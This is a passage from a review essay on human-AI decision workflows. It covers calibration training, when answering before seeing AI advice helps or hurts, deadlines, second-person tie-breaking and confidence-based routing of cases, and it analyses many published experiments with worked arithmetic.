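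The second experiment compared three ways to improve calibration among 241 people working without AI. One group had to name features of the case that favoured the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong. A second group bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first completed 20 practice cases with feedback. After each case, they learned the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

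All three groups were more accurate than people who received no help. Only feedback and thinking of the opposite answer significantly reduced calibration error, and people found the latter more mentally demanding. People who received no help were worse calibrated than these two groups, but rated their own confidence as more appropriate. A designer therefore can't rely on users' own ratings to find out whether they are well calibrated.

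In the third experiment, 117 people used the AI, about half of them after a feedback session. The feedback group had a lower calibration error and less under-reliance. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher stated confidence. But their over-reliance was not significantly lower, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy when people initially disagreed with the AI.

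Feedback also improved people's first answers, which were right 78% of the time. This alone could explain why they gave fewer wrong final answers when the AI was right, which is how Ma and colleagues measured under-reliance. The feedback session gave people both practice at predicting incomes and information about their confidence, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The experiment supports training people on questions with known answers before they start work, but it is weak evidence that better calibration leads to better use of AI.

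The feedback group also made more errors than the other group when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Choosing the more confident side makes sense only if that side's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right, so Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before training its users.

### Knowing when to defer

Even perfect calibration isn't enough to tell people when to defer. The two people in the Brier score example were equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated, but one was 70% sure of every answer and the other was 90% sure of half and 50% sure of the rest. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the first person can do no better than follow it every time and score 80%. The second can keep the surer answers and follow the AI on the others, for a score of 85%:

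0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85

If the second person becomes overconfident and reports 95% and 85% instead, they still distinguish good answers from bad ones equally well, but both figures are now above the AI's 80%. If they defer only when they are less sure than the AI, they will never defer, and their score will fall back to 70%. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show mathematically that a less accurate partner can produce better combined answers than a more accurate one if it is better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones.

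People are more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are less confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI on visual reasoning puzzles. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had given their first answer the lowest of five confidence ratings, and 36% of the time when they had given it the highest. This pattern helps only if people's more confident answers are more often right.

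There is little evidence that AI advice helps people tell whether their answers are right. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received advice gave more accurate answers, and those with more confidence in themselves also tended to be more accurate. The advice did not significantly change the link between self-confidence and accuracy. Confidence in the AI had no clear link with accuracy, which suggests that general trust in the AI is a poor guide to when to accept its advice.

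A trial with physicians suggests that reminding people of their responsibility when they disagree with an AI can improve their accuracy and calibration. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases, rate their confidence, and then see advice from GPT-5.2. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about who was responsible for the diagnosis. Physicians in one group received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. Their final diagnoses were right 72% of the time, compared with 59% in the control group, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was 0.04, compared with 0.15. In a group told that it shared responsibility equally with the AI, the gap was 0.38.

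All four groups answered first, so the trial shows that calibration can vary widely within a two-step workflow. However, physicians rated their confidence again only when the AI disagreed with them, so the trial did not measure how much the AI's agreement reassured them, including when both were wrong.

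## When reasoning first makes the result worse

People who have already answered tend to discount the AI's advice, and an AI that has seen their answer may just repeat it. In both cases, people can miss good advice as well as bad. Whether reasoning first helps overall depends on how many right AI answers people reject for each wrong one they avoid, and on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. Deadlines, onlookers and badly designed first steps can also make the result worse.

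### The break-even point

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, a the uptake when it is right, and b the uptake when it is wrong. The person ends up right by accepting a right AI answer or rejecting a wrong one:

accuracy in disagreements = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Suppose people in a one-step workflow side with the AI in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. That workflow doesn't record people's own answers, so a disagreement here means a case they would have answered differently alone. Suppose also that answering first lowers both rates by 30 percentage points, to 40% and 20%.

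| | AI right in 60% of disagreements | AI right in 40% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 62% | 58% |
| Two-step | 56% | 64% |

The same change in behaviour costs 6 points in one column and gains 6 in the other. If answering first lowers a by Δa and b by Δb, accuracy changes by

(1 − q)Δb − qΔa

so the step helps only if Δb / Δa is greater than q / (1 − q). When both uptakes fall equally, the break-even point is q = 0.5. At q = 0.75, the uptake of wrong answers has to fall three times as far as the uptake of right ones.

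*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, counting all trials rather than only disagreements. Between the first and last of its four designs, participants lost 0.88 percentage points in rejecting the AI's wrong answers for each point they gained in accepting its right ones. That is close to the one-for-one exchange expected if they had simply agreed with the AI more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, they could have lost three points for each point gained without becoming less accurate overall. For the same reason, a first step lowers accuracy if it reverses this exchange at a similar rate, so that people reject more wrong answers but accept fewer right ones.

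Accepting less advice also makes people's accuracy less predictable. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases. If people follow it in two-thirds of cases, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33%, when they override only right answers, to 100%, when they override only wrong ones. If they follow it in 90% of cases, the range narrows to between 57% and 77%. (The paper gives 43.3% and 77.7%, but overriding one answer in ten can change accuracy by at most ten points.) To benefit from the wider range, people need to be good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

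Working through a case before seeing the AI's answer may improve the person's own answer, a benefit the derivation leaves out because it treats that answer as fixed. In the running example, people with uptakes of 70% and 50% end up getting about 80% of all cases right, and those with uptakes of 40% and 20% get 77%. If answering first also raised the accuracy of the second group's own answers from 70% to 75%, their final accuracy would return to 80%. Such an improvement is hard to measure because people in a one-step group don't give unaided answers to compare against.

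### What a stronger AI changes

The AI is right in more than half of the disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than the person. This is true however much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, and A and p are the accuracies of the AI and the person, then

q / (1 − q) = [A / (1 − A)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The table applies this to a person who is right 70% of the time. To break even, answering first must reduce uptake of the AI's wrong answers by some multiple of the amount it reduces uptake of the right ones. The last column gives that multiple.

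| AI accuracy | AI right in disagreements | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 79% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 89% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 98% | 42 |

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the requirement gets stricter as they share more errors. In the running example, if both are wrong in 12 cases instead of 6, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements instead of 63%.

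The AI's accuracy alone isn't enough to find the break-even point. In the face-matching experiment, the AI was right 92.5% of the time but in only 64% of the cases where it and a participant disagreed, because the participants were nearly as accurate. How people should use the same AI can also differ from person to person. Gor and colleagues found that strong quiz teams tended to use too little of the AIs' advice and weak teams too much.

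The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* leads to a similar conclusion. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the best criterion is neutral, with no general tendency to accept or reject the AI's answers. When the AI is more accurate, a general tendency to accept its answers improves the result. A first step that only makes people more reluctant to accept those answers therefore shifts their criterion in the wrong direction when the AI is more accurate than they are.

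An overall figure can hide important differences between cases. An AI that is right in 80% of all its disagreements with people may be right in only 30% of those about one rare condition. If developers can identify such cases in advance, they can ask people to reason first only in those cases.

### Working against the clock

People may not have time to answer first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants to imagine they sat on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept, using seven documents, including a newspaper article, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet. A chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model,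 could answer questions about all seven.

Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes; people in a pilot without a time limit took about 20. Participants could use the chatbot for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or not at all. Late access resembles a two-step workflow, although nobody had to commit to a decision before the chatbot became available.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays. A researcher checked 100 participants' essays by hand and agreed with the model 94.7% of the time on whether a given argument was present. The one-sidedness score is the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

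| | Early | Continuous | Late | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall score out of 7, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall score out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

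With 10 minutes, early and continuous access both led to significantly better essays than late access. No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that early access was better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly.

The best-supported result is that the effect of access timing depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001). The harm from late access under a tight deadline is also well supported, but the benefit with ample time is less certain. If we average the late and no-chatbot groups and compare them with the other two, the difference at 30 minutes is about 1.2 points, or nearly three standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence, but it concerns starting without the chatbot, whether or not people get it later, and Zhi and colleagues don't report this comparison.

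People who had 10 minutes and late access could use the chatbot for just over three minutes. When asked how they had approached the task, 38% described using the chatbot little or not at all, and on average the group added only 0.68 arguments after it became available. Their essays scored 1.9 points lower than the early group's but contained only 1.1 fewer arguments. The rest of the score gap must come from fewer references and source assessments or from more penalties, so hurried writing may account for part of it.

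An extra 20 minutes raised average scores by 3.9 points with late access to the chatbot and 3.0 with no chatbot, but by only 0.7 with early access and 1.2 with continuous access. With the extra time, people who had the chatbot from the start added hardly any arguments that it had not also given them. They also opened fewer documents while writing. Given 30 minutes, those with continuous access opened an average of 2.4, compared with 3.6 for those without a chatbot.

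People with late access to the chatbot did not score higher on their essays than people who never had it. The clearest benefit of late access was that, with 30 minutes, it led to significantly less one-sided essays than having no chatbot, with about as many arguments. Of the 48 people in the late group, 15 became less one-sided after the chatbot became available. Eight of them had argued only against the offer and then added an average of 2.2 arguments for it that the chatbot had also mentioned. Continuous access also led to significantly less one-sided essays than having no chatbot, but those essays contained fewer arguments. At 10 minutes, the only significant difference was that late access led to less one-sided essays than early access, but these too contained fewer arguments.

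Participants summarised the documents from memory as a test of recall. Among those given 10 minutes, the timing of chatbot access made no significant difference. Among those given 30 minutes, people without the chatbot remembered significantly more than those with continuous access, and their advantage over the early group was just short of significant. The late group scored in between and did not differ significantly from any other group, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that working alone first protects memory.

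In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied deadlines using a series of short questions. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy. In the second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. About half saw timers, including one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien but did not enforce it.

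| | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Matched the AI when it was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no timers | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Two-step, no timers | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| One-step, timers | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Two-step, timers | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With timers, people who answered first were significantly slower and over-relied on the AI significantly less, but they weren't significantly more accurate. At these speeds, someone in the one-step group would answer about 29 questions and earn 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with 22 questions and 17 points in the two-step group. Without timers, both would earn about 12 points. Answering first therefore reduced output by roughly a quarter under time pressure and hardly at all otherwise. In the chatbot experiment, people had only one essay to write, so they couldn't trade quantity for quality, and the lost time made the essay worse.

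Some people may still benefit from answering before they see the AI's advice, even under time pressure. Another group in the same experiment saw the advice before answering, after answering or not at all, in random order. On hard, timed questions, the half of this group most prone to over-reliance were right 70% of the time when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The others were about as accurate either way and faster with immediate advice. Swaroop and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They also found that over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted over-reliance in the second, so software might be able to identify which users need to answer first.

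The effect of time pressure also depends on which step people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues, who found that shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance on the AI, while shortening the time for revision usually reduced it. People who have no time to examine the AI's answer can keep their first answer.

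### Mistakes in the intermediate steps

Some workflows ask people to reason in stages before they give a first answer, which creates more chances to make a mistake. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 233 people checked ten factual claims, each made up of three smaller facts. The AI system used GPT-3.5 to divide the claims and another language model to check the parts, both now well out of date. The system was right about seven of the ten claims.

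All four groups answered before seeing the AI's verdict. The first group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the verdict. The second did the same but also saw how the AI had judged each of the claim's three parts. The third judged the three parts separately before seeing the AI's judgements. The fourth did the same and also rated how useful each supporting document was. The columns for right and wrong verdicts average the published results for the individual claims.

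| | AI right | AI wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Whole claim, AI's steps shown | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Step by step, AI's steps shown | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Step by step, with document ratings | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The group that judged whole claims and saw only the verdict was significantly more accurate than each of the others. Showing people the AI's steps, without asking them to work through the parts themselves, accounted for most of its 5-point lead over the step-by-step group. Working step by step then raised accuracy by 10 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 6 when the AI was right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 62% of the time. It was right 70% of the time, so overall accuracy fell by about a point, which was not a significant difference.

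He et al. suggest that people who get one part wrong see that the AI disagrees with them, begin to doubt the AI, and reject its correct verdict. Among people who worked step by step, the half who judged the parts more accurately switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, compared with 41% for the less accurate half. However, the more accurate half may simply have been better at the task, and trust, as measured by questionnaires, did not differ significantly between the four groups.

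Another possible explanation is that people who can't confirm one part of a claim may reject the whole claim, even if they trust the AI. Responses to a claim about the wartime service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief, suggest this. The supplied documents did not contain enough information to check one of the claim's three parts. The AI correctly called the claim true, as did 80% of the people who judged it as a whole and saw only the verdict, 63% of those who also saw the AI's steps, and 50% of those who worked step by step. Another claim also had a part that nobody could check, but that claim was false, so rejecting it for this reason would have been correct. The groups that judged whole claims did only slightly better on it than the step-by-step group.

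The evidence is mixed on whether working step by step protects people from misleading advice. On two of the three claims that the AI got wrong, the step-by-step group did better than people who judged whole claims and saw only the verdict. On the third, it did much worse (15% against 33%), which cancelled out the gain.

### Reluctance to be seen relying on AI

A two-step workflow records each time someone abandons their own answer for the AI's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* tested how people behave when an employer can see those switches. The researcher hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers always chose a category before seeing the AI's suggestion. They hoped to be invited back at double the pay, and a human-resources specialist scored them to guide that decision. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and,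 for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Making workers' switches visible reduced uptake of the AI's advice from 64% to 56% and final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no more selective about the advice, since every 100 switches produced a net gain of about 78 right answers in both groups. Their final accuracy was lower because they switched less often, and the AI was right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements.

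All the workers knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist already knew about their good work history made no difference. When 93 of the workers later rated other people's records, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their bonus depended on choosing accurate colleagues.

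Another result suggests that workers feared looking unsure of themselves. They could choose one strength for the company to emphasise in public feedback, and the share choosing confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26% when the feedback would also mention their AI use. This evidence is weaker because the instructions had reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers.

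The experiment doesn't show that recording first answers is harmful in itself, because everyone in it answered first. The company also recorded the control group's switches, and those workers still adopted the AI's answer in most disagreements. Every worker ended up more accurate with the AI than without it. An employer could avoid much of the problem by keeping first answers out of performance reviews and telling staff so. The paper raises, but doesn't test, the possibility that in workplaces that admire heavy use of AI, visibility might instead make people accept too many of the AI's answers.

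### Careless first answers

Buçinca and colleagues expected that people who had answered first would be curious about why the AI disagreed. Someone who enters a careless answer just to see the AI's has little reason to be curious. If they copy the AI, the result is the same as in a one-step workflow but takes an extra click, and if they keep their own answer, final accuracy falls. In the running example, with uptakes of 40% and 20%, lowering first-answer accuracy from 70% to 60% reduces final accuracy from 77% to 70%.

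Carelessness also makes agreement misleading. In the running example, answers shared by the person and the AI are right about 90% of the time. If the person guesses instead, they will still agree with the AI in half of yes/no cases, but those shared answers will be right only 80% of the time, the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

A quick first answer may also make people less willing to check the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's two most likely answers. In a qualitative analysis of the questions, these suggestions tended to fail when checking them would have taken more effort than the person had put into their original answer.

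Requiring people to enter an answer doesn't make them think about it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three designs meant to make people think failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Designers can give people a reason to take the first answer seriously. In the image-sorting job, workers who disagreed with the AI could choose only between their own first answer and the AI's, so they couldn't replace a careless first answer with any of the other 14 categories. This rule also prevents people from switching to a better third answer prompted by the AI's suggestion. Designers can instead reward both first and final answers, as Kovach and colleagues did.

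Some evidence suggests that carelessness isn't a serious problem in short, paid experiments. Workers in the control group of the image-sorting job spent an average of 21 seconds on each first answer. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, people's own answers were about as accurate in the round with the AI as in the rounds without it. People who use the same system every day for months may behave differently, especially if they have to work through a queue of cases.

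### When giving reasons hurts

Asking people to explain their first answer can change that answer. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had college students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

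Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to features that aren't the best guide to the decision, and that evaluating many features makes the options seem more alike. A similar problem could affect a radiologist who recognises an abnormality at once but struggles to describe the features that revealed it. If the workflow requires a written rationale, the radiologist may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

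The document ratings in the fact-checking experiment may be a related case. They were supposed to make people examine the evidence more carefully, but accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, and people reported significantly more mental effort than in any other group. He and colleagues think the effort outweighed the benefit. The experiment cannot show whether the ratings also led people to focus on the wrong evidence.

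Other experiments found no such harm. Writing a supporting reason did not make Koriat and colleagues' volunteers less accurate, and having to justify their decisions made students better at judging an AI's writing suggestions. People can defend their answers in those tasks with facts or arguments, but jam preferences depend largely on taste, and agreement with experts is a debatable measure of whether they are right.

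Designers therefore have more reason to ask for a written rationale when a decision depends on evidence that people can state, as in accounting or fact-checking. When a judgement depends on recognition, as in matching faces, people can record most of the necessary information by giving a first answer and a confidence rating, without explaining what they saw.

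## Using the two independent answers without asking for a revision

In a two-step workflow, people have to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, and they often decide badly. Software can avoid this step by collecting the person's and the AI's answers separately and applying a fixed rule to them. If the software always used the person's answer, or always used the AI's, there would be no reason to collect the other one. To settle disagreements well, it needs more information, such as a second person's answer or the AI's confidence.

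### Asking a second person

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the same yes/no question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie.

Let p be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

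accuracy = pA + p(1 − A)p + (1 − p)Ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the AI. In the running example, where people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this gives

0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

The method is right 82.6% of the time, and the second person has to answer 38% of the cases.

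The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person can skip every case that the first two votes have already settled. The method therefore departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. It beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are right more often than the AI is:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) > A

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the AI does better alone |
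|---|---|
| 51.1% | 52% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

The first row comes from an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51.1% of the time. If the people in the running example were that inaccurate, the method would be right about 66% of the time, far below the AI's 80%.

### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting rearrests. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI and applied the rule to each pair's answers. They compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

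The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3. In four datasets, however, the interval for the gain included zero. The rearrest predictions, where the gain was 5.8 points, made up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases and so strongly influenced the pooled figure. A simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

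Three of the datasets came from two-step workflows in which people could revise their answers as soon as they saw the AI's. The gains in these datasets were 5.8 points for rearrests, 4.7 for skin lesions and 4.6 for deepfakes, although the skin-lesion result is based on only 24 images and could be due to chance. In the other datasets, people either saw the AI's answer from the start or judged the same cases in separate rounds with and without it.

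The researchers also compared the method with 16 designs that gave people explanations or other information about the AI. The tie-break method did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses were on the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time. On that task, the method beat ordinary AI advice by 6.6 points, but people who got the advice and were told how accurate the AI was did 6 points better still. When an AI is much more accurate than its users, telling them so may work better than getting second opinions.

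### Why the second person does better

On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in 33 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13 (these don't add up to 33 because of rounding). The last column of the table uses these figures to estimate how many disagreements each approach would settle correctly.

| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | Settled correctly, out of 34 |
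|---|---|---|---|
| Person who received the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| Second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% | 21 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 0% | 21 |

People who received advice rejected most of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected about two-thirds of its right ones. The second person accepted more of both, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

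Berger and colleagues explain the gap with signal detection theory. They conclude that people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and also accept too little of it. The averages in the table suggest that the second problem matters more. The advised people's d′ was about 0.43 and the second person's about 0.48, so they separated right AI answers from wrong ones almost equally badly. But their criteria were very different, at 0.63 and −0.31 respectively. The second person gave the same answer as the AI more often than the advised people did, without having seen it, because the second person and the AI both tended to be right.

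By the same averages, the tie-break method was about as accurate as the AI alone, since both settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and results differed between tasks. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so there was good reason to involve people. But the tie-break method's pooled gain over advice doesn't establish that it is more accurate than letting the AI decide.

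Shared errors make the method less accurate. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the second person would reject a wrong AI answer about 69% of the time, which is how often people were right in general. The actual figure was 47%, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. In the running example, rates of 71% and 47% would lower the method's accuracy from 82.6% to about 80%.

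People who are good at judging advice can match the method without involving a second person. In the running example, someone with no general tendency to accept or reject the AI's answers would need a d′ of about 1.05 to do so. Participants in the face-matching experiment reached about 1.2.

### Who should break ties, and what it costs

How well the method works depends heavily on who the second person is. In the datasets that allowed this comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the first person was from the least accurate group, the method beat AI advice by 17 points with a second person from the most accurate group, but did 1 point worse than AI advice with another person from the least accurate group. When the first person was from the most accurate group, the method beat AI advice by 5.6 points with a second person from the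 same group, but did 2.9 points worse with one from the least accurate group. The researchers suggest giving routine cases to junior staff and having senior staff break ties.

The second person had to answer 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The paper gives the lower figure as 22% in one passage, but its detailed results show 20% for experienced colonoscopists. The people who received AI advice had no second opinion, so the comparison doesn't show whether giving them one would have been a better use of the extra labour.

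The method also does badly when the AI is wrong. In those cases it was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. When the AI was right, it was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. If the two differences from people with advice stayed the same, the method would be more accurate overall than they were as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The method is a poor choice if the AI's rare errors are the most dangerous ones, because a second person will often overrule a first person who was right.

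The researchers created the pairs afterwards, so these data don't show how the method works in practice. In a real workplace, the second person would know that every case they received had caused a disagreement. They might take more care, or they might guess what the AI had said. The first person might take less care, knowing that someone else would settle any disagreement. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, their answers agree, so nobody is alerted to it.

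### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Software can also use the person's first answer to decide whether to show the AI's answer. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 workers on Mechanical Turk. For each of 50 defendants, workers estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%. An algorithm made its own estimate without using the worker's answer. A second model then used the case information and both estimates to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the worker's. Workers who saw the estimate could revise their own.

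The researchers trained the second model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. They compared it with showing advice always, never or at random. They also compared it with an ideal system that knew the outcomes and showed the algorithm's estimate exactly when it was more accurate. The table converts the published scores to Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the average weight of advice when people saw the algorithm's estimate.

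| Advice shown after the first answer | Brier score | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| At random | 0.245 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.230 | 0.32 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.219 | 0.81 |
| When it was actually more accurate | 0.175 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.20 | – |

The group with selective advice did significantly better than the group with constant advice, even though they saw advice for only 37% of defendants. But performance was poor overall. Between 30% and 33% of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored between 0.21 and 0.22, about the same as the group with selective advice.

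Noti and Chen also report that this group beat the algorithm on average absolute error. Extreme predictions do well on that measure when most outcomes are the same. Someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have beaten every group on it, including the one with ideal advice. The Brier score is more informative here, and the algorithm alone did better on it than this group.

People responded much more strongly to advice when they saw it less often. Within the group that saw advice at random, those who happened to see it less often also followed it more closely. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it. The group that saw advice at random still did worse than the group that always saw it, so showing advice less often did not by itself improve accuracy.

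Constant advice also changed people's first answers. People who never saw advice gave a risk of 0% in 10.5% of their predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted 0%, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did. People who saw advice selectively predicted 0% in 11.0% of their predictions. Showing fewer AI answers may therefore help keep people's first answers independent, and any rule that combines those answers with the AI's depends on that independence.

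The selective system led to fewer false alarms but more missed violations. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court would have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable.

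### Adapting the kind of help

Other systems choose what help to give without first asking the person to answer the same case. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built one to help people choose exercises for fictional people. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both. It chose based on the person's answers to earlier questions, their need for cognition and the subject of the question.

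The researchers used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the best results, to train the system on data from 142 people. They then tested it in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, people using the version trained to maximise accuracy were significantly more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. The version trained to help people learn the task was less successful. People learned more from it than from the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition.

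The accuracy result has a serious limitation. The system's inputs also included whether the AI's recommendation was right, and it tended to withhold help when the recommendation was wrong. A news article from Harvard's engineering school describes this input as the AI's confidence, but the experiments used the correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Like the ideal system in the defendant experiment, their system shows what good timing could achieve if software could reliably detect the AI's errors.

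### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

An AI's confidence can also determine who decides a case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this using true and false statements based on Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities to be well calibrated.

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be how often people are right when they see x. The AI should decide whenever

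max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each while seeing the AI's probability. People were right 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a guess. They were right about 79% of the time when it gave 81%, so they would have done better to follow the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give the remaining statements to people.

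A second experiment, in September 2024, compared five policies. Average time counts statements decided by the AI as taking no human time.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 |
| Person, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| Person, with one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI if confident, otherwise person without its probability | 74.7% | 16 |
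| AI if confident, otherwise person with its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate and saved more than half of the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they still had to judge made no significant difference, because the AI was unsure about those statements and its probabilities added little information.

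The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which policy is in use. This was not exactly true. People who did not see the AI's probability did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. Even so, the predictions for all five policies were within 1.6 points of the results.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated how much accuracy could improve if the software collected people's own probabilities and combined them with the AI's. The best statistical rule they found was right 75.3% of the time, almost the same as the 74.9% from dividing up the statements. This suggests that asking everyone for an answer first would add little. But the evidence is indirect, because the people whose answers they used had already seen the AI's probability, and independent answers might contain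 more information.

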